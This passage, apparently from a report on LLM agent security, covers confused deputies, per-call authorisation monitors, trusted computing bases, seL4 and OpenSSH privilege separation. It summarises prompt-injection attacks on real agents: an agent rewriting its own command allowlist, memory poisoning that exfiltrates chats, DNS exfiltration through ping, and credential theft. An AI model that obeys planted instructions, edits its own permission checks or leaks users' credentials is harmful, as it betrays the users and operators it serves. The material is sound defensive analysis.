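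But the agent's problem is also harder, because the model reads the user's request and the stranger's message as one text, and no part of the program corresponds to what the user wanted. Letting the model switch between two sets of permissions would not help, because the model would choose which set to use, and the stranger's text could affect the choice. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), which studies agents that leak data through web requests, the uncertainty in the traditional problem is about which party the deputy serves, whereas with an agent it is about what that party intended.

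*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows what it would take to resolve this. The same action, such as deleting a particular file, can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it, so a defence has to know which inputs contained the instructions the agent followed. The paper defines a function that returns this information, but presents it as an ideal that real defences can only approximate, because they have to infer the answer from the workings of a neural network. Tymshare could solve its problem with a new system call because the compiler's purposes were already explicit in its code.

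David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but a system built on a language model keeps some risk, and an application that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use of one. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. In the invoice example, an assistant that had read the stranger's email could not spend the user's money, because the stranger may not spend it. But the assistant also could not pay Acme's invoice after reading it, because Acme may not spend the user's money either.

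*Conflux* (2026) describes a defence with a similar rule and a way to make exceptions. An action counts as privilege escalation if anyone whose input influenced it lacked authority for it, but a person can extend another's authority, up to the limit of their own, through a recorded grant. A user could perhaps grant Acme the right to request payments to Acme's account. Under this rule, reading an unauthorised person's input before acting can block an action that would have been allowed earlier. A stranger could therefore stop a legitimate payment by sending an email that the assistant reads first.

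Capabilities help with part of the problem. References to approved payees identify the account and determine whether the tool may pay it, but not on whose behalf the model chose it. Suppose the user's landlord is also an approved payee, and an attacker's message claims that Acme has cancelled its invoice and the rent is overdue. The assistant might then pay the landlord with a valid capability. As with the trusted program that writes 41 or 42, the attacker determined the outcome without supplying a reference.

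In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for agents that hand subtasks to other agents. The monitor ran outside the model and checked each action against a capability listing the permitted purpose, kinds of data, operations and destinations. In 45 test cases with planted instructions, two open models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 cases, and the monitor blocked every one. But Tran-Truong and colleagues also proved that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see. Under such a monitor, an assistant that may email Acme can send Acme anything it has read. The monitor doesn't infer what the user intended, so it also cannot correct a grant that is too broad.

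### Showing a tool and authorising a call

Agent frameworks, the ready-made libraries from which developers build harnesses, often leave even the part of the problem that ordinary software can handle to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examines what widely used frameworks do by default once a model has produced a harmful tool call. It distinguishes "capability gating", which determines which tools the model can see and request, from per-call authorisation, which determines whether a particular call, with its actual arguments, may go ahead. "Capabilities" here means tools, not unforgeable references.

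A framework might give the model a tool for changing the account that receives a business's payouts. The framework can check that the requested tool exists and that the account number is text in the right format, but a call with an attacker's account number would pass both checks. If nothing else checks the call, the model's request is enough to authorize the change.

Mellafe Zuvic read fixed versions of the public source code of three projects, looking for a check on argument values that runs before the tool does and refuses the call if anything goes wrong. All three projects limit which tools the model can request, and none has such a check by default:

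- LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, looks up the tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs it. Developers can add a step in which a person approves the call.
- LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. A tool can ask for human approval only if its author wrote that in.
- The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company, has a list of permitted actions and can use a key with limited scope. Within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and other values that the model supplies.

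Mellafe Zuvic treats these as design choices that leave the check to whoever builds the product, not as vulnerabilities. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may do more checking. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the audit as evidence that the frameworks' defaults lag behind published defences.

To show that the gap matters, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a simulated merchant and fed it a fixed tool call that switched the payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call, but ScopeGate, a checking program Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked it. ScopeGate allows a call only if the tool is on a list, restricted arguments have approved values, any amount of money is below a ceiling, and the request carries an identifier that prevents accidental repeats, if the tool needs one. It refuses everything else, including calls that cause an error. The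 people who run the system write the lists and limits, and the model can neither change them nor supply values for them. Otherwise the text that corrupted the call could corrupt the policy too.

The study also draws on a companion test of how often models attempt such calls. Across 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. Individual rates ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. Attacks worked much better when they presented the action as a necessary part of the user's task, which raised Mistral Large's rate from 3% to 46%. These rates are far above those in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, but Mellafe Zuvic counted every attempted call, even if the agent did not hide it. The companion test also used one author's attacks, all in single-turn scenarios.

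ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, including some that used disguised characters or malformed amounts. An earlier version had let through the special value "not a number" as an amount, because a simple comparison with the ceiling failed to catch it. Mellafe Zuvic then had another model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds, telling it each time why the previous call had failed. The attacking model made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. In simulated payment tasks, three models each attempted the unauthorised payout in all 10 trials, and ScopeGate refused those calls as well. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls. These tests are small, and the same person wrote the defence and the prepared attacks. They are good evidence that ScopeGate enforces its lists, but little evidence of how easy it would be to write adequate lists for a busy business.

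ScopeGate's check looks like the name checks that Hardy rejected, since it compares text with a list. It is more workable here because a business can often list the accounts it pays, whereas the compiler's customers could legitimately name almost any file. But the assistant could still pay the wrong account on the list, up to the ceiling. The check also depends on someone keeping the list correct. If Acme changes banks and emails its new account number, ScopeGate will block the payment until an operator adds the account, and the operator must first check whether the email came from Acme.

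## The trusted computing base and the place of the model

ScopeGate stops a bad payment only if its code is correct, its list of approved accounts is right, and the operating system prevents the model from changing either. A flaw in any of these could let the stranger's payment through, so they all belong to the trusted computing base. Listing everything in the invoice assistant's trusted computing base shows how much a design depends on the language model.

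### Two definitions

The US Department of Defense wrote the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, to grade commercial computers that would hold classified information. Its standard definition of the trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy. Designers must build the base so that nothing outside it has to be trusted. In some computers the base includes the entire operating system, and it extends into application programs if they enforce part of the policy. Even a perfect base depends on administrators entering correct settings, such as each user's security clearance or, in ScopeGate, the list of accounts.

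*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the base as the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that "can misbehave without affecting security". This definition usually picks out the same parts as the earlier one, but it is easier to apply to software that nobody designed for security. For example, the assistant's mail tool is not a protection mechanism, but if it can read the payments key, it belongs to the base because a bug in it can leak the key.

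Lampson and colleagues also described a way to keep the base small. Deciding whether to grant a request may require searching databases and contacting distant servers, but once a program has gathered the evidence, a very simple algorithm can check that it justifies access. Only that algorithm and the encryption it relies on need to be in the base. The system should also be "fail-secure", meaning that a broken untrusted component may cause it to wrongly refuse access but never to wrongly grant it. In the invoice example, the model could find the invoice and propose a payment, and a small program could check the proposal. If the stranger tricked the model, Acme might go unpaid, but the model could not pay the stranger.

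A component is trusted if its failure can break the security policy, whether or not it deserves that trust. It is trustworthy if it will not fail. An accountant with sole control of a company's bank account is trusted even while stealing from it. Security engineers therefore try to keep the trusted part of a system as small as possible and to make that part trustworthy.

### The reference monitor

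The Department of Defense took its model of a good base from a 1972 report that James P. Anderson's company wrote for the US Air Force. The report introduced the reference monitor and set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

- It must always be invoked, so that no request can reach a resource without a check.
- It must be tamper-proof, so that the programs it restrains cannot alter it.
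- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. The Department of Defense observed that no test of a system as complex as a computer can be exhaustive, so a later attack might still succeed. When developers add security to a finished system, the trusted computing base tends to spread through most of it, and the only available evidence of its security is testing. The department therefore put such systems in its lower grades.

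Agent developers can easily miss the requirement that the monitor always be invoked, because an agent often has several ways to produce the same effect. In *Beyond Guardrails* (2026), Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa planted an instruction in a file that an agent had to read, telling it to fetch a protected marker from outside its workspace and send it to a local web address. The agent obtained the marker in 6 of 10 runs with all its tools, and in 6 of 10 runs after the researchers removed several tools from its interface. When they changed the file's permissions so that only the superuser could read it, the agent tried in 8 of 10 runs and never succeeded. The test shows that an agent can still produce a tool's effects after the tool is hidden from the model, but it covered only one small model and one set of software, so the rates are weak evidence about other agents.

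### A verified base

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how completely people can check a small trusted base. Mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) applies the rule of thumb that programmers leave one to three bugs per thousand lines, which implies thousands of bugs in each system. seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It provides little more than isolation, communication and control over hardware, and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary processes.

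Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, wrote a precise specification of the core's behaviour and a mathematical proof, checked by software, that the C code follows it. The group first completed the proof in July 2009, and its *Proof Statistics* gives the figures at that point. The core had 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, including work on new tools.

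According to Heiser, the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Some of the newer proofs show that the specification has the properties users want, including that seL4 can keep one program's data secret from another. Verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which makes the method impractical for a mainstream operating system.

The first proof (Klein, 2009) assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, was correct, along with the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware. A separate set of tools now checks that the compiled program means the same as the C code, so a compiler bug can no longer invalidate the proof unnoticed. This follows Lampson and colleagues' method, in which a complicated program runs outside the trusted computing base and a checker inspects its result.

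The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the core in a sound initial state.
- The hardware works as its formal model predicts.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
- For the secrecy proof, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. The foundation knows this to be false, because the model leaves out timing.

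Heiser adds that the proofs cover only computers using a single processor core. These gaps matter in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced a release that followed an audit of unverified code and fixed problems in unverified configurations. It credited Anthropic with reporting some of them.

Heiser writes that verification takes seL4 out of the trusted computing base, because a proved kernel no longer has to be trusted. By the Department of Defense's definition, seL4 stays in the base because the security policy still depends on it, and the proof makes it trustworthy. Either way, the proof does not cover the programs that run on seL4, so a faulty payment tool would still pay the wrong account.

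### Counting the base for the invoice assistant

Which components belong to the trusted computing base depends on the policy. Suppose the policy allows payments only to approved payees, up to a limit, and forbids anyone outside from learning the payments key. Every design depends on the hardware, the operating system and the payment service. The table shows what else each of three designs depends on.

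| Design | Added to the base | Is a model in the base? |
|---|---|---|
| The model holds the key and every tool | the model, the harness, the mail and payment tools | yes |
| A second model approves each call | the approving model and its instructions, the harness, the payment tool | yes, the approving model |
| A fixed program checks each call | the checking program, the list of payees and the ceiling, the harness, the payment tool | no |

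In the first design, only the model's judgement enforces either rule, because the payment service accepts any request with a valid key. The model is therefore part of the base, and it takes the stranger's email as input, so the base is hardly tamper-proof. If the model runs on another company's servers, every request to the model includes the key, so those servers are part of the base too.

In the second design, the payment tool keeps the key, and the harness calls a second model to approve each payment. The first model is now outside the base, because a correct verdict from the second would block any forbidden payment the first proposed, but the second model is now inside it. The harness can ensure that the second model is always invoked, but nobody can analyse that model completely, and the text it judges may steer it. If it reads the emails to check whether Acme requested the payment,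 the stranger's text reaches it directly. If it sees only the account and the amount, the stranger has much less room to manipulate it, but it has no way to determine whose account it is. A list of approved accounts would solve that problem, but a fixed program could then do the check instead of the model.

The third design uses such a program, and its trusted computing base includes the list, the ceiling, and the people who edit them, but no model. If a model writes the list, that model is in the base again. The mail tool stays outside the base only if it can reach neither the key nor the payment tool. The harness is still in the base, and it may be a large program with many other jobs, which is a reason to run the checker and the payment tool separately from it.

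The model is outside the trusted computing base only for rules that a program can check. The user also wants the assistant to pay the right invoice, and only the model reads invoices, so the model is in the base for that requirement in all three designs.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should adopt the third approach as a general rule, treating the model as untrusted and enforcing the security policy outside it. The researchers come from Google, NVIDIA, and several universities and security organisations, and some also worked on Christodorescu and colleagues' report.

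The security argument treats the model like a process under an operating system. An operating system does not assume that a process behaves well, and must safely handle any request a hostile one sends. The argument likewise does not depend on whether the model resists manipulation, has undesirable aims of its own or contains a planted backdoor. The goal is to prevent forbidden actions whatever their cause. A model that proposes a forbidden payment to a stranger has not breached security if the monitor blocks the payment. A separate objection is that a very able model might defeat the monitor itself.

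In this scheme, the trusted computing base consists of the operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the agent, the policy and the reference monitor. Tools are generally outside it, except for any parts that help enforce the policy. The monitor can be spread over several checkpoints, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a filter on network traffic, provided that no security-relevant action can bypass them.

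Christodorescu and colleagues wrote earlier that the model is a central part of the trusted computing base in many AI systems. Their report is consistent with the newer position because it describes how developers build many products, while the later paper is about how they should build them.

### Eleven attacks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks that security researchers demonstrated on real products, and records which of five principles each one violated. The principles are least privilege, complete mediation, a tamper-resistant base, secure information flow (keeping sensitive data out of places that should not have it), and mitigating the "human weak link" (designing for people who approve things carelessly or configure them wrongly).

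| Principle violated | Number of attacks | Targets or names of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | all |
| Least privilege | 6 | Microsoft Copilot, Devin (two attacks), Cursor, Claude Code, AI ClickFix |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek, Terminal DiLLMa |
| Tamper-resistant base | 2 | ChatGPT's memory feature, Amp |
| Human weak link | 2 | ChatGPT Operator, AI ClickFix |

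The attack on Amp, a coding agent, shows why a monitor has to be tamper-proof. Amp could edit the settings file that listed the commands it could run without asking. Planted text instructed it to add the attacker's commands to the list. In the attack on ChatGPT's memory feature, a web page or document planted instructions among the user preferences that the app stored. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. In AI ClickFix, a web page got an agent to click a button that copied a command, then open a terminal and paste it in. Four of the eleven attacks exposed credentials.

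The counts are approximate because the accompanying descriptions sometimes disagree with the table. For example, the description for Cursor, a code editor, includes violations of complete mediation and tamper resistance that the table omits. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose site Embrace The Red is among the paper's listed affiliations. The attacks mostly aimed to steal data or take over a machine, which may be why all of them involve information flow. The attacks show that the principles describe real failures, but not how common each kind of failure is.

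The paper also argues that following the principles could have prevented the attacks. Some fixes are straightforward, such as preventing the agent from changing Amp's settings file, but others don't exist yet. In one attack, a malicious page led ChatGPT Operator to copy personal details from a site where the user was logged in. The paper recommends isolation or control of information flows to prevent this, but calls building such a mechanism for language models an open problem.

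### A monitor that is right 99% of the time

A model that always gave the correct verdict would be a good monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues consider one that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, and compare it to an unreliable no-execute bit, the hardware setting that stops a processor from running data as code. A memory defence built on such a bit would offer little protection.

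A 99% success rate would be excellent against accidents, but an attacker will search for the remaining 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50% at 69 attempts and reaches about 63% at 100 and 95% at 300. Repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chances against a rule that refuses every unlisted account.

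Real attacks are not independent of each other. A message that fails once may fail every time, which helps the defender. But the attacker can learn from each refusal, reword the message, and keep using a version that works.

A defence can depend on chance and still be strong. An attacker could guess a random 128-bit token, but the odds are about one in 3.4 × 10³⁸ per guess, and skill does not improve them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly distinguishes conventional trusted computing bases, which are either predictable or have a probability of failure that cryptography bounds, from language models, whose errors have no such bound.

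Fixed monitors also make mistakes, and they repeat them reliably. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran the network command `ping` without asking. Before `ping` contacts a named computer, it has that name looked up, and the lookup can reach an attacker's server, so an attacker could smuggle out data as part of the name. Developers can correct such a rule, and the correction stays in place. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that narrowing the set of permitted actions preserves every earlier prohibition, as long as the enforcement itself does not change. Retraining a model does not guarantee that it will still follow earlier prohibitions.

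### Are robust models enough?

Many developers rely mainly on training models to resist injection and on filtering their inputs and outputs, often with another model. They have a good case, since at most 0.5% of attacks succeeded against the most resistant models in tests by Dziemian and colleagues and by Mellafe Zuvic. If a filter caught 99% of attacks and failed independently of a model with a 0.5% failure rate, one attempt in 20,000 would succeed. An attacker would then need to send about 14,000 emails for an even chance of success, and the user would probably notice.

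Models can also apply rules that programs cannot express. Whether a message contains sensitive data depends on the people and the situation, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that no formal policy language captures this. It also accepts that controls outside the model can take engineering effort, slow the system and make it less useful. People often switch off checks that get in their way, and the attack on Cursor worked only if the developer had disabled approvals. Fixed checks also run on ordinary operating systems with thousands of bugs, so it is unfair to compare a fallible model with an infallible program.

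The weakest part of this case is its assumption that the model and the filter fail independently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites 2024 work by Neal Mangaokar and colleagues to show that an attacker can develop one attack against the model and another against its guard, then combine them to get past both.

A published success rate also covers only the attacks that someone tried. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs the attack around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass defences against prompt injection. The same year, Nishit Pandya and colleagues broke defences that train a model to ignore instructions in data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes from these two studies that attackers keep succeeding without much extra effort, and notes that defences for image-recognition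 models failed in the same way years earlier. Both studies tested the defences of their time, so they do not measure how the strongest models of late 2026 would fare, but they show that a low success rate for existing attacks is poor evidence of a low rate for new ones.

An attacker could also target many users instead of sending 14,000 emails to one person. If the attacker sent one email to each of a million assistants, a success rate of one in 20,000 would produce about 50 fraudulent payments, and no user would see more than one odd message.

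*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two reasons why even a well-trained model should not be the only safeguard. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous about what the user has authorised, and a model's behaviour can change from run to run or with small changes to its input. A separate check enforces written rules consistently, but it does not resolve the ambiguity, because a person still has to write rules that match what the user wants, which the paper treats as an unsolved problem.

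The paper allows for robust models and filters alongside fixed checks. Claude Code, for example, combines a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and optional isolation by the operating system. If the model is the only safeguard, its error rate is the system's error rate, but a better model is still useful with a fixed check behind it because it proposes fewer forbidden actions and wastes less of the user's time.

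The fixed check on payments is worth having however good the model is, because a list of payees and a payment limit are easy to write and a misdirected payment can cost a lot. A rule for whether a reply to Acme reveals too much about the user's finances is much harder to write, so the user has to rely on the model's judgement or read the draft before it goes out.

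## Privilege separation, or using a key without holding it

If the harness holds the payments key, any serious bug in the harness can expose it. Developers can reduce this risk by moving the key, and the code that uses it, into a small separate process. Provos and colleagues call this method privilege separation. One part of a program keeps the special access, and the rest must send it a request for any operation that needs that access.

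Their example is OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to distant computers over an encrypted connection. An OpenSSH server has to protect the machine's password database and its host key, a private key whose signatures prove to a client that it has reached the right machine. Before privilege separation, a single process with superuser access handled each connection. It could not give up that access after login, because SSH lets the two sides renew their encryption keys mid-session, which takes another signature with the host key. The same process also decrypted, decompressed and interpreted data sent by strangers, so an exploitable bug in any of that code could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

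### The monitor and the worker

With privilege separation, the server runs two processes for each connection. The monitor keeps superuser access. The worker handles all the network traffic, and before login it can do almost nothing else. It makes an empty directory the top of its file system, so it cannot name any file outside that directory, and switches to an otherwise unused account. It can send the monitor three kinds of request over a private socket:

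- An *information* request asks for an answer that takes privilege to obtain, such as whether a password is correct. Most requests are of this kind.
- A *capability* request asks for a file descriptor, which is close to a capability in the strict sense. For example, the monitor can open a terminal for the user and pass the worker the open descriptor.
- A *change of identity* request asks for the worker to continue as the user who has just logged in. Unix has no portable way for an unprivileged process to do this. The worker therefore hands over its state and exits, and the monitor starts a new worker, which switches to the user's account and loads the state.

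The state includes encryption keys, packet counters and the compression library's working memory. The monitor passes it on without interpreting it, so corrupted state can harm only the new worker. Sharing the compression memory required complicated code that had its own bugs. According to MIT's lecture notes *Privilege separation in OpenSSH*, OpenSSH's developers removed that code in 2016 by dropping compression before login.

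The monitor also acts as a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states and accepts only certain requests from the worker in each. At first the worker can make only two requests, one for a set of numbers for the key exchange and one for a signature. Next it can only check whether a user name is valid, and after that it can submit passwords or other proofs of identity. If the worker makes a request that the current state does not permit, the monitor shuts down.

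No request to the monitor returns the private host key. The worker sends the monitor a hash, a short digest of some data, and gets back a signature. The signature can't feasibly be used to work out the private key, though anyone can check it with the matching public key. The MIT notes state the rule as "Can't get private key, can only sign with it". Similarly, the worker can test a password but cannot read the password database.

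The server also has to erase the host key from the worker's memory, because a new Unix process ordinarily starts with a copy of its parent's memory. Security researcher Solar Designer (2024), in *CVE-2024-6387*, describes an apparent failure to do this in Red Hat's version of OpenSSH. The worker's log recorded the destruction of private keys at a point when the worker should have had none left. Solar Designer at first worried that keys had survived there, but concluded that only the log was wrong.

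### One login

Suppose a user logs in with a password:

1. The client connects. The server starts a monitor, which starts a worker, and the worker begins reading what the client sends.
2. The client and the worker agree on encryption keys. If this requires numbers from a file on the server, the worker asks the monitor for them.
3. The worker computes a hash of everything the two sides have exchanged and asks the monitor to sign it. The client checks the signature against the host's public key. From here on the connection is encrypted.
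4. The client sends a user name. The monitor looks it up, remembers it and tells the worker whether it is valid. If it is not, the exchange continues, but every login attempt fails.
5. The client sends a password, and the worker passes it to the monitor, which checks it and replies only that it is right or wrong.
6. If the password is right, the monitor collects the worker's state and starts a new worker under the user's account.
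7. The new worker asks for a terminal, and the monitor opens one and passes it the descriptor.

The monitor checks the password itself, so an attacker who controls the worker cannot fake a successful login. When the server authenticates a user with a challenge, a fresh value that the user must answer correctly, the monitor also creates and remembers the challenge. If the worker chose it, an attacker could reuse an old challenge with a known answer.

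### Cost and benefit

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines, or 2%, and added about 3,000. They then counted about 26,000 lines, including outside libraries, and found that 67.7% ran without privilege. For OpenSSH's own code the share was 75%, and the monitor accounted for only 900 lines.

Privilege separation had little effect on speed because bulk data never passes through the monitor. On a laptop of the time, an uncompressed login took 0.767 seconds without separation and 0.774 seconds with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Sending a 10-megabyte file took 1.989 seconds without separation and 1.994 seconds with it.

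Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of new bugs would no longer give an attacker extra privilege. This assumes that bugs are spread fairly evenly over the code. They also examined five known bugs, each of which had let an attacker become superuser:

| Location of the bug | Must the attacker log in first? | Access gained with separation |
|---|---|---|
| Function that processes network packets | no | the unprivileged worker's |
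| zlib, an outside compression library | no | the unprivileged worker's |
| Challenge-response login | no | the unprivileged worker's |
| Code for channels within a connection | yes | the user's own |
| Code for passing Kerberos login tickets | yes | the user's own |

Separation would have contained all five. The sample is small, but there is reason to expect separation to contain more than two thirds of bugs. The worker reads arbitrary input from strangers, while the monitor accepts only a few requests in a fixed format, so attackers can reach bugs in the worker more easily.

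Some of the most serious bugs since then have been in the privileged part. *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024), by the security company Qualys, describes one that let an attacker run code as superuser without logging in. When the time limit for login ran out, an alarm interrupted the privileged process and ran code that was unsafe at that moment. Developers had fixed the bug in 2006 and accidentally brought it back in October 2020. Qualys found over 14 million potentially vulnerable servers on the internet. Solar Designer then found a similar bug in the worker of some Red Hat versions, but its immediate impact was lower because the worker has less privilege.

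Separation also doesn't help if the monitor's own check is wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* (2026) describes a flaw on Alpine Linux and some similar systems. An account that should never accept a password has an asterisk instead of a password hash. The system's hashing function also returned an asterisk when it failed, which it did for any password over 256 characters, so the two matched and the server let the attacker in. In the design that Provos and colleagues describe, the monitor does this check, so an attacker would not need to take over either process.

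### What a captured worker can still do

An attacker who takes over a worker before login can send the monitor any request the current state permits. The attacker gains little by guessing passwords this way, because any client can guess them by trying to log in.

The signature request is more useful to the attacker. Suppose the attacker has intercepted another client's connection to the server. The attacker can send the hash from that connection through the captured worker and use the monitor's signature to pose as the server. The monitor cannot prevent this by inspecting the request, because a hash does not reveal which connection it came from. According to the MIT notes, the signature is useless for later connections, which involve new random values. But until the bug is fixed, the attacker could connect again, capture another worker and get another signature.

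A captured worker can also use the network, for instance to send spam or attack other machines, and try to exhaust the server's memory or processing time. It can send the monitor malformed requests to look for bugs. Provos and colleagues assume that the operating system's interface is secure, but they cite a flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker run code in the kernel.

After login, a captured worker has the user's access, which the user normally has anyway. But if an administrator has restricted the account to certain commands, a bug in the worker might let the user run others. Provos and colleagues considered adding a third process to keep network decryption separate from the user's commands, but decided against it because it would slow data transfer and add complexity.

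### OpenSSH today

According to the MIT notes from 2026, OpenSSH still uses the same basic design, though its developers have been moving the parts into separate programs. In *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?* (2024), OpenSSH developer Damien Miller outlined the plan, which has a listener that accepts connections, a monitor for each connection, and one worker before login and another after it. The aim is for the processes to share very little code and inherit no memory from one another. According to OpenSSH's release notes for version 10.0 (2025), the code for the login phase now runs as its own program, `sshd-auth`, and shares no memory with the code for the rest of the connection. The server also unloads the login code after login.

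The boundary between the processes still needs work. OpenSSH 10.4 (July 2026) has stricter checks on the state that the processes pass to one another, according to its release notes. On a few old systems that cannot pass file descriptors between processes, the process that serves the user after login keeps superuser access, so the developers have disabled two forwarding features there, according to Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing* (2026).

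The client, which runs on the user's computer, has no such division. Damien Miller (2026), in *Call for testing*, says there is some desire to divide it so that the code that handles network traffic can run in a sandbox.

### Related methods

A *sandbox* restricts what a program may ask of the operating system. An ordinary sandbox does not track whether a user has logged in, so it has to allow everything a logged-in user might need, even to an attacker who has not logged in. Privilege separation works inside the application, where the monitor tracks the progress of the login. The two methods work well together, and OpenSSH runs its pre-login worker in a sandbox. Before version 10.4, the server logged an error and continued if the Linux sandbox failed to start, but now it stops.

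A *signing agent* is a separate program that holds keys and signs on request. OpenSSH's agent, `ssh-agent`, usually holds a user's private keys on the user's computer. It works much like the monitor, but it serves many programs instead of following one connection through its stages.

A *hardware security module* is a dedicated device that stores the key and signs with it internally. Even an attacker with superuser access to the server can normally only request signatures, not copy the key, whereas an attacker who takes over an OpenSSH monitor can copy any key in its memory. OpenSSH can use host keys stored in such devices, so the private key need not be on the server's disk.

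A *key service* signs data over a network, so many machines can use one key without having a copy. The service can also record each request and refuse some. But each machine must prove it is allowed to use the service, often with its own credential. A thief who steals that credential can request signatures until someone cancels it.

### Secrecy and control of use

All the methods above except the sandbox keep a key secret from the programs that use it. A system can do this and still fail to control the key's use, that is, to limit what people who cannot read the key can get the system to do with it.

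An attacker who copies the host key can impersonate the server until its owner replaces the key and clients stop accepting the old one. If the attacker has only captured workers, they can no longer get signatures once administrators fix the bug, and the server can keep its key. But a single signature can sometimes do lasting harm even if the attacker never sees the key, for example if it approves a malicious software update.

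A flaw in `ssh-agent` let remote users misuse keys that they could not read. Users can let a remote computer send requests to their agent, and can limit which destinations a key may be used for. The agent relies on a special message to recognise remote requests. According to OpenSSH's notes for version 10.5 (August 2026), a locked agent refused this message, so remote users could later perform operations intended only for local use, including some with restricted keys.

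The same release tightened control of the host key. After login, a client can ask the server to prove that it holds its other host keys, and each key can now make at most one signature in answer to such a request. OpenSSH often limits the number and timing of signatures because the monitor cannot check the content of a hash.

For the invoice assistant, a limit on the number of payments would help less, because even one payment to the stranger is a loss. Unlike OpenSSH's monitor, the payment tool can read the request, so it can check the account and the amount before using the key. But the key is a bearer token, which can't sign anything, so the tool can't return a harmless signature for the model to use. It has to send the whole payment request itself, as a broker for an agent does.

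## Keeping credentials away from a language model

An OpenSSH worker process can obtain signatures made with the host key but can never read the key. Language model agents need the same credential isolation because they also handle text from strangers. A model is easier to take over than the worker, since the attacker needs only a persuasive message rather than a bug in the code. Many agents nevertheless run with their credentials where the model can reach them.

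### Where agents keep credentials

A credential enters the prompt when a user pastes a key into the chat, or when a developer writes one into the model's standing instructions. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how the surrounding software then copies the text into the conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, generated code and error messages. These records exist so that people and programs can retrieve them later, and a user who deletes the original message cannot tell how many copies of the key remain.

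Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and usually passes on to every program it starts. Developers use them to keep keys out of source code. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a comparison of agents with operating systems, finds that every tool process, sub-agent and tool server inherits an agent's credentials, and that any process under the same user account can read them. The variables are outside the model's context window, but if the model can run shell commands, it can print them all with one command, and the harness returns the output to the model. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that environment variables hold the keys to several services in one place, and that reading them does not appear in file access logs.

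Any tool that reads files can read configuration files on disk, and the credentials in them can leak without an attacker. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a project's settings in an online document and email the link to colleagues. The settings include credentials, so the summary may include them too.

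Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher, acting as the attacker, persuaded an employee to paste a routine-looking request into Claude Code. One step of the request was to read the file with the employee's cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for instructions from outsiders had nothing to detect, because the instruction came from the user.

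After a login, a website gives the browser another kind of credential, a session token, which the browser sends with every later request. An agent that operates the browser has ambient authority, since it can use the account without reading the token. If the model can get code to run in the page, that code can read the token. One attack in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* stole a DeepSeek chatbot user's token this way and took over the account.

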